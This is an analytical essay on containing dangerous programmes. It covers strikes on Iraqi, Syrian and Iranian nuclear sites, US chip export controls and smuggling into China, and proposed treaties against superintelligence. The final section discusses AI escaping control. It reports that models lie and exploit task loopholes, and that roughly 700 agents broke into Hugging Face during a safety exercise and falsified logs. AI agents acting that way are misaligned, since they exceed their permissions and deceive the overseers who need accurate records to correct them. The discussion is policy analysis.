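In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria that North Korea had helped to build. The reactor had not yet started operating. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the raid would be militarily simple but refused because he expected "severe blowback", Fuhrmann writes. Few governments objected to the Israeli raid, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not announce the raid, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so its president, Bashar al-Assad, had no public defeat to avenge.

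After Israel bombed its reactor, Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more, and is not known to have built another. This is the best example of a single strike ending a project without a war. But the strike was not the only reason Syria did not rebuild. Syria relied on North Korea for the technology, so it could not easily replace the reactor, and it was in a civil war from 2011.

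A few years later, Iran lost about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz to Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Officials in Barack Obama's administration estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. Other experts thought the delay was shorter because Iran replaced the machines and soon raised its output of enriched uranium. The sabotage did not cause a war, but even by the officials' estimate, it only delayed the programme, allowing more time for the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement.

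### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran's nuclear programme was far more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been when Israel bombed their reactors. Iran had several enrichment plants, could make its own centrifuges and had enriched uranium close to weapons grade. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building a bomb.

- **12 June 2025:** The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance because it has not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. On the same day, Iran tells the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.
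- **13 June 2025:** Israel begins a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joins.
- **28 February 2026:** A longer war with the United States and Israel begins, in which strikes again damage nuclear facilities.
- **9 September 2026:** The IAEA's board votes to report Iran to the Security Council.
- **19 November 2026:** The United States, Britain, France and Germany press Iran at the board to let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

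The board voted in September, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. It had waited at first to give Iran time to change course, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements, the last in March 2026. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports a result of 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

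The board had reported Iran to the Council once before, in February 2006. According to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), the Council demanded a halt to enrichment that July and imposed sanctions in December. Russia and China can veto any new measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The old UN sanctions had already returned the previous September, so the Council had less left to threaten.

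The fighting was still going on at the time of the vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and that Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

### What the bombs destroyed and what inspectors lost

Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. In the quarter before the November meeting, they inspected only Bushehr, a nuclear power station that the strikes left undamaged.

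The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. How much survived is unclear, though The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

Inspectors know even less about the Isfahan enrichment plant. They were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels that Israel and the United States bombed, but nobody has confirmed this.

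A hidden plant could be quite small and still matter. If it starts with 60 per cent uranium, it needs only about 60 separative work units to enrich enough for one bomb. A single chain of 170 of Iran's basic centrifuges, each doing 0.9 units a year, would need

60 / (170 × 0.9) ≈ 0.39 years

or a little under five months. More modern centrifuges would be faster. This assumes that Iran can reach the surviving uranium and has a working chain of centrifuges, neither of which inspectors can check.

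The IAEA says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, Hürriyet Daily News reported, but this doesn't mean Iran has diverted any. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that Iran says its aims are peaceful. The agency has asked Iran to take small technical steps that would let inspectors return gradually.

Iran argues that it can't safely prepare information about damaged sites during a war. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Like any state under attack, Iran also has a reason to stay silent, because declaring where its uranium is might show Israel and the United States what to bomb next. A government is more likely to accept inspections when it believes an honest declaration will make an attack less likely.

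### Whether force set Iran back

The BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from an Israeli research institute, says that Israel incapacitated the nuclear programme in each of the three countries. On this view, Iran lost plants it had spent two decades building, and Israel and the United States showed that they could strike again if it rebuilt them. They attacked again eight months later. A lack of visible construction at the old plants would support this view, but satellites can't show work inside tunnels.

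The opposing view is that the attacks ended the inspections and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer set out the argument in 2011 in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She expected strikes to work best against countries that had barely started a nuclear programme, because rebuilding might seem too expensive and foreign suppliers might refuse to help. She thought a country like Iran, which could already produce nuclear material for a bomb but whose leaders had not agreed to build one, might respond by speeding up. It would have the skills to rebuild, and its leaders would have a new reason to want a deterrent.

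Fuhrmann and Kreps gave similar reasons in 2012 for doubting that strikes on Iran would work: its plants were scattered, some were probably secret, and its engineers could rebuild without much foreign help. They overestimated how much scattering would protect the plants, since the attackers hit all three enrichment sites known to be operating. But their concern about secrecy was justified, because nobody can yet say where the Isfahan plant is. It is too early to know how quickly Iran could rebuild.

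Both views can be partly right because they concern different meanings of containment. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent would be enough for about ten bombs at most. To make more, Iran would need new enrichment plants, so the attacks probably limited the size of any arsenal it could build soon. They may have done much less to delay the first bomb, which needs only a small part of the uranium and a small plant. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had moved the stockpile. Now other governments have to rely on spies and satellites to detect a move.

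There is no direct evidence of how the attacks changed what Iran's leaders want. Iraq's reaction in 1981 suggests that bombing can strengthen the desire for a bomb, but Iraq was able to work in secret for ten years without another Israeli raid. Iran has faced two major attacks within a year, by enemies with excellent intelligence about its programme, and may decide that trying again is too dangerous. Repeated attacks could enforce that choice for some time. However, the attacks have led to a conflict that, by September 2026, had spread to tankers and to American targets in Jordan, and Israel and the United States might have to fight another whenever they suspected that Iran was rebuilding.

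### Why Iran and not North Korea

The closest comparison with Iran in June 2025 is North Korea in June 1994, though Iran's position was much weaker in some ways.

| | North Korea, June 1994 | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | A defence treaty with China | Support from Russia and China, but neither had promised to fight |
| Means of retaliation | An army of about a million and artillery in range of Seoul | Missiles that could reach Israel, threats to oil shipping, and allied militias |
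| Stage of the programme | Perhaps one or two bombs, and fuel for five or six more | Uranium for about ten bombs, if enriched further |
| Neighbours and rivals | South Korea opposed a war | Israel wanted to attack and did so first |

The threat of retaliation probably mattered most. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, as saying that the North Koreans would "be coming south" if the United States carried out an Osirak-style raid there. Iran could kill Israelis and disrupt the oil trade, but it could not threaten Israel with an invasion. The stage of the programme explains little, since both countries were close enough to alarm the United States.

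The attitude of neighbours also mattered. The United States needed South Korea's cooperation for a strike on North Korea, and South Korea would have suffered most of the damage. Israel considered the Iranian programme a threat to its existence and was willing to act before the Americans joined in. Some of Iran's Arab neighbours had also wanted a strike, at least in earlier years. Fuhrmann names King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia as one of them, though the Saudi government condemned Israel's attack in 2025.

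Many people draw the simpler lesson that Iran suffered these attacks because it stopped short of a bomb. Michael Hershman, a former American military intelligence officer, made a version of this argument in Stars and Stripes in June 2026. He accepts that Seoul's exposure to attack and China's support for North Korea limit what the United States can do. But he thinks other governments have also learned from North Korea that having a bomb brings American restraint, while stopping short of one "invites maximum punishment".

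Lacking a bomb is not enough to bring an attack. The United States did not attack North Korea in the twelve years between the 1994 crisis and the North's first nuclear test. Nobody bombed South Korea or Taiwan, which gave up their programmes. Nor did Israel or the United States bomb Iran's plants while Iran kept to the 2015 agreement, when it was much further from a bomb than in 2025. Having a bomb does not prevent every attack either. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear centre in 1991, and Iran fired on Israel in 2024.

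The timing of the attack on Iran suggests that Israel acted partly because attacking had become less risky. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, but Israel waited until June 2025 to attack. During 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and had damaged Iran's air defences. Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium had also grown, so the danger increased as the risk of attacking fell. But if Israel had cared only about how close Iran was to a bomb, it would have had reason to attack sooner.

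Hershman's argument is more convincing about a country that already has an arsenal. If Iran had been able to destroy Tel Aviv with a nuclear missile, Israel and the United States would very likely have been more cautious. But to reach that position, Iran would first have had to pass through a period when its enemies knew, or suspected, that it was about to get a bomb and could still stop it. North Korea got through that period with its artillery aimed at Seoul, whereas Iran had lost much of its own protection by the time Israel attacked.

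## Whether AI development can be blocked by restricting chips

Sanctions and inspections could slow nuclear programmes because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which few plants can produce. Some researchers think governments could gain similar control over AI by restricting advanced computer chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of what such restrictions can do.

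### Why people compare chips with fissile material

An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training. Engineers count the computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose that an H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum. To train GPT-4 in 90 days, a developer would need

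2 × 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 6,400 chips

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that price, 6,400 would cost about $200 million. The largest models need far more. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of such chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. A site of that size would be very hard to hide.

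Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Belfield reports that many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers, whereas the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so a government could restrict them without restricting the chips in phones and laptops.

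### Where the comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress differences between the two technologies, and four of those differences matter for chip restrictions.

AI has far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, so a country that loses access to AI chips loses much more than a weapons option and has more reason to resist. Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart. A power reactor needs only low-enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched beyond that level. The same AI chips can train a translation service or a model that helps hackers, and inspecting the chips does not show which they were used for.

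Trained models are also easy to copy. Someone who obtains the weights can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Private companies build most leading AI models, whereas governments ran the early nuclear weapons programmes. These AI companies want to sell worldwide, and chipmakers lose money when a government closes a market. But a few large companies with shareholders and detailed accounts may be easier to regulate than a foreign government's secret laboratory.

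Finally, chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. They emit no radiation, and they contain nothing like the americium that let inspectors date North Korea's plutonium. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the 6,400 chips in the GPT-4 example would draw about 9 megawatts. Many factories use that much power, and a search for gigawatt data centres would miss a site that small. Hatz also cites a more optimistic study by Baker, who thinks inspectors could make the problem manageable by concentrating on hardware and developing inspection methods in advance.

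Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because nuclear history supplies concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals. That seems right for research. But a government that hopes to stop an AI programme by withholding chips needs AI to resemble nuclear weapons more closely, in that the dangerous work must be impossible without a scarce material.

### What the United States restricts

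The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls are a form of denial, in the sense used earlier, because they can work even if China's government concedes nothing.

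A year later the United States tightened the controls and extended them to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A third round in December 2024 added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department had to remind exporters that the controls covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

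American export controls can cover a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if its makers used American software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. The December 2024 rules also covered foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip. The United States exempted some companies in allied countries from parts of these rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

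These rules give the United States leverage over chipmakers, much as dollar payments give it leverage over foreign banks. The United States still needs cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies make machines and parts that American firms can't quickly replace. Belfield thinks these governments take part because they worry about China and value their alliance with the United States. They could stop if they came to think the lost sales mattered more.

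American policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with about the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Exporters also had to pay an American laboratory to test the chips, and list any remote users from eight places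 including North Korea.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The United States approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back following guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reported that in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, where it had sold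 $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter.

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented computing. Chinese companies could previously use restricted chips by renting them abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, North Korea or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that already has the chips may need permission if it starts serving such customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

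The November rule also requires licences, with some exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So the United States restricts access to computing more widely than before, but no longer has an export control specifically on AI models.

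### How many chips smugglers moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to that of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The 90 per cent range was 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations pointed to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. The estimate is higher because it allows for undetected smuggling.

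If 300,000 is a quarter of China's other supply, that supply was about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total at the middle estimate, with a range from a fifth to more than half. At the high end, smuggling would have been China's largest source of computing power.

Trade records give a rough estimate of chip smuggling into China through one route, Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). At the ordinary price of $31,000 for each H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. The estimate is rough because smugglers charge more than this and customs errors could explain some of the gap.

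CNAS (2025) instead searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers may exaggerate or list the same chips twice. All three methods suggest large-scale smuggling, but none can give a precise total.

### What the controls achieved

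China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Epoch AI also reports that the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it helps Google design, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Export controls cannot explain the whole difference, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres, but Chinese companies would hardly have bought so many smuggled chips if they could get enough legally.

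The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in computing power. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. The same month, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That was the highest score among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The index combines several tests, so the difference of about 12 points can't be converted directly into a lead in months.

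Supporters say the controls bought time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that controls on chipmaking equipment still raise China's cost of producing chips in large numbers, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. If so, the controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, which can be smuggled.

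Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after 2022, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C became good enough for many uses, though still behind Nvidia's best. It also reports that American officials came to favour H200 sales partly because they hoped the sales would slow China's drive for chip independence.

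China's response to the H200 offer partly supports the critics. If the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, the Chinese government was keeping out nearly a third as much computing power as the country had at the end of 2025. A government desperate for chips would have let them in, so China seems to have decided that protecting its own industry was worth a slower supply, perhaps because it had seen the United States cut off sales before. But it had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022, so outside pressure probably strengthened an existing ambition, as with North Korea and the bomb.

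Chip controls can slow China's AI development at first and still strengthen its chip industry later. A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 in 2023 had no equal substitute, so the controls held it back at once. Any gain to China from substitution will come later, because building a chip industry takes many years. The controls will therefore look more successful if the next few years are decisive for AI than if the competition lasts for decades.

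China can also retaliate in ways that North Korea can't. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China had just threatened countermeasures over the new rule. It had suspended but not lifted its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and could restrict rare earths again, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States therefore has to weigh each new chip control against the risk of losing supplies its industries need.

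### Why a fixed compute limit goes out of date

The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Skilled designers may need less than the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, but they cannot keep cutting the amount every year. Enriching a given quantity of uranium also takes the same separative work as it did in 1945, although centrifuges use far less electricity than older plants did.

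DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. That is a fifth of the figure for GPT-4, which was released 22 months earlier, and R1 does better on most tests. Because R1 is the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster than the roughly 2.4-fold a year these figures imply. However, two models are a small sample, and outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's compute.

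A broader estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of five to fourteen months. This means a fall of 2.8 times a year, or between 1.8 and 5.3 times. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

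1 / log₁₀ *r* years

The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty against superintelligence that would prohibit training above this limit. The threefold rate is close to the 2024 estimate, and the sixfold rate is slightly above the top of that estimate's range. The sixtyfold rate is an assumption, included to show the effect of very fast progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | When a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under the limit | Limit needed in three years to be as strict as 10²⁴ now |
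|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit would stop blocking today's large models within about four years. Lowering the limit to keep up would bring much smaller computers under control. On the earlier assumption about speed, a developer would need about 430 H100s, worth roughly $13.5 million, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ten weeks. After three years, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s, worth $500,000, could reach in the same time. Inspectors would then have to watch for clusters about a twenty-seventh of the size. After three years at the sixtyfold rate, the limit would be so low that one H100 could reach it in a little over three hours. Such a rate seems unlikely to last that long, but if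 it did, no compute limit would be enforceable.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts meet regularly to revise the compute limit. The experts would lower it when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, and would leave a safety margin because tests of AI models are imprecise. Regular revision would be better than a fixed limit, but officials would always be reacting to progress that had already happened.

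A limit on computing power might slow the fall in how much of it developers need. Developers find efficient methods partly by running experiments on large computers, and they often train small models on the output of bigger ones. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, but such research would be much harder to police than the chip trade because researchers can exchange an idea in a conversation.

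Export controls meant only to keep China behind the United States are less vulnerable to falling compute requirements, because American developers benefit from better methods too. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued for three years, a country's fixed stock of chips would shrink about sixteenfold relative to quarterly sales. But if compute requirements fell threefold each year over the same period, the country could use those chips to train models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start.

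A country cut off from chips can therefore fall further behind the leaders even as its own models come closer to any given level of danger. A lasting lead is valuable if the main fear is that China will gain a military advantage over the United States. But chip controls can only delay the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger depends little on whether better models exist elsewhere.

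### What a small sanctioned state could do

North Korea is a long way from building a leading AI model. A 2024 survey by Hyuk Kim for 38 North found North Korean research on using AI for nuclear reactor safety, war games and surveillance, some of it with Chinese and other foreign co-authors. In March 2025, state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of AI-equipped attack drones. This work needs far less computing power than training a model like GPT-4. The UN's 2017 ban on machinery covers computers, and American export controls cover advanced chips, so North Korea cannot legally buy the hardware for a large model.

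Chip controls that work fairly well against a country as large as China could still let through enough chips for a small one such as North Korea. The 6,400 H100s in the GPT-4 example equal about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling into China. They would cost less than a seventh of what North Korean hackers took from Bybit in 2025, so money would not necessarily stop North Korea. It already has brokers in China who buy other forbidden goods. It would also need reliable electricity, spare parts and engineers who know how to run thousands of chips together, and the lack of engineers may be the hardest to overcome.

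Renting would be cheaper than buying. On the same assumptions, 750 H100s could do the computing for a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. At $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost around $8 million. American sanctions forbid American companies to sell such services to North Korea, but its IT workers already use false identities to get jobs abroad and could use them to rent computers. A data centre that checks only a customer's name and payment might not notice. The November rule makes this harder by requiring checks on who owns or controls customers, but its 750-chip limit is set with large Chinese companies in mind, and a small state could do a lot with fewer chips.

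A state that stole a finished model would not have to train its own. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met a security standard that would probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a government's hackers. North Korea has skilled hackers, and some of its IT workers have been employed inside Western companies. AI companies have improved their security since then, but one successful theft would be enough, because the owner couldn't recover every copy.

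A state does not need to steal open-weight models. DeepSeek published R1's weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes. One server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model. North Korea would need to smuggle in only one such server to use R1, and a few more to adapt it or remove its safeguards. The strongest open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, but they improve every year.

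North Korea can also use foreign companies' models online. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used its Claude models to get and keep jobs they lacked the skills to do. Such access may be more useful than a domestic model to a government that earns money through fraud and theft. Chip controls don't prevent this, though AI companies can close the accounts they catch.

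Chip restrictions could probably stop North Korea from training a model that rivals the leading ones, but they are much less likely to stop it from using a capable model, because some developers publish theirs for others to copy. No state has made its nuclear warheads available in this way, so a state that wants nuclear weapons usually has to build its own.

### Proposals for an agreement on chips

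Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards and check whether each country followed them. Members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not comply.

The agreement would develop in stages. Each chip would first get a unique number in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would later randomly check that chips were at their registered locations. Manufacturers might then build in features that report a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together. Members would use access to chips to enforce the agency's AI standards only at the last stage.

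Countries that joined would get a steady supply of chips and some assurance that others were not training dangerous models in secret. Those that refused would have to rely on chips they already owned, which become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for decades. A country that was cut off could regain access by complying, and Belfield points out that the present controls offer China no such path. The agreement would lower *q* in the earlier inequality, which is the chance of punishment for a government that holds back.

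Other proposals put more weight on sharing benefits. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own AI companies, share AI's benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries outside the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add production quotas and limits built into the chips. Scher and colleagues would use export controls and ordinary economic sanctions against countries that refused to join their treaty.

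Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement would encourage smuggling, but in 2024 he considered smuggling relatively small and insignificant. Epoch AI's later estimate makes that view hard to maintain. A registry would help officials find out where a particular chip had gone, which they often don't know today. It would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved.

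Poorer countries might also see the agreement as unfair, as many see the NPT. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who compare the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable.

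China's position therefore matters most. Belfield thinks an AI agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such a group could withhold the best chips as long as only its members could make them. If China learned to make comparable chips in large numbers, it could sell them to any country the group had cut off, just as it buys oil from Iran today. If China joined, a small country that refused would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips, though it could still download published models.

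## Threats and treaty enforcement against AI projects

Other governments failed to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, but they could still deter it from using one. They may not get that second chance with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect a superintelligence to escape its makers' control soon after they build it. If they are right, a threat to retaliate against its use would come too late, and limiting the number of superintelligences would not help, because one would be enough to cause the harm. Containment would then require stopping or delaying development.

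### Whether building it is the danger

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence mentioned earlier, accept this premise. They point out that developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour by hand, and cannot read its goals from its weights. Today's models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might permanently disempower the people who tried to correct it. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

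James Fearon, whose theory of war helped explain the Korean crises, is more doubtful. He contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection whose contributors disagree about whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, and that he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely.

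Developers have already lost control of weaker systems for short periods. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident shows that AI systems can act together against their developers' wishes, but not whether people could regain control of a much more capable system.

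If the main danger is misuse, governments have more time. Building a model that can help design biological weapons need not cause any harm, and other states could threaten to retaliate if the state that built it used it for that purpose. The threat would work better against a government than against terrorists, who have no territory to lose. If the main danger is military advantage, a state that falls behind can strengthen its defences, build its own systems or rely on its nuclear weapons. In both cases, limiting a programme or deterring its use could be enough, as with nuclear weapons. A complete ban on development is much easier to justify if the main danger is loss of control.

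### Would every government hold back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build a superintelligence, since they would die too. If a leader failed to understand, a coalition of major powers could deter him by making clear that it would treat the attempt as a threat to its members' lives. If he went ahead anyway, the coalition might have to use force, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a last resort. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

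Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe, and a simple model shows how much. Let *p* be the chance that a project escapes control and kills everyone, and *D* the loss if it does. Let *G* be the gain from controlling a superintelligence, and *H* the harm if a rival controls one instead. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds one if this country holds back. If a country that decides to build is sure to finish first, a calculating leader will build when

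(1 − *p*)(*G* + *rH*) > (1 − *r*)*pD*

The table uses invented values of 10 for *G* and *H*, and 100 for *D*.

| Chance of disaster (*p*) | Chance that a rival builds anyway (*r*) | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 9.5 | 5 | Build |
| 25% | 0 | 7.5 | 25 | Hold back |
| 25% | 80% | 13.5 | 5 | Build |
| 95% | 80% | 0.9 | 19 | Hold back |

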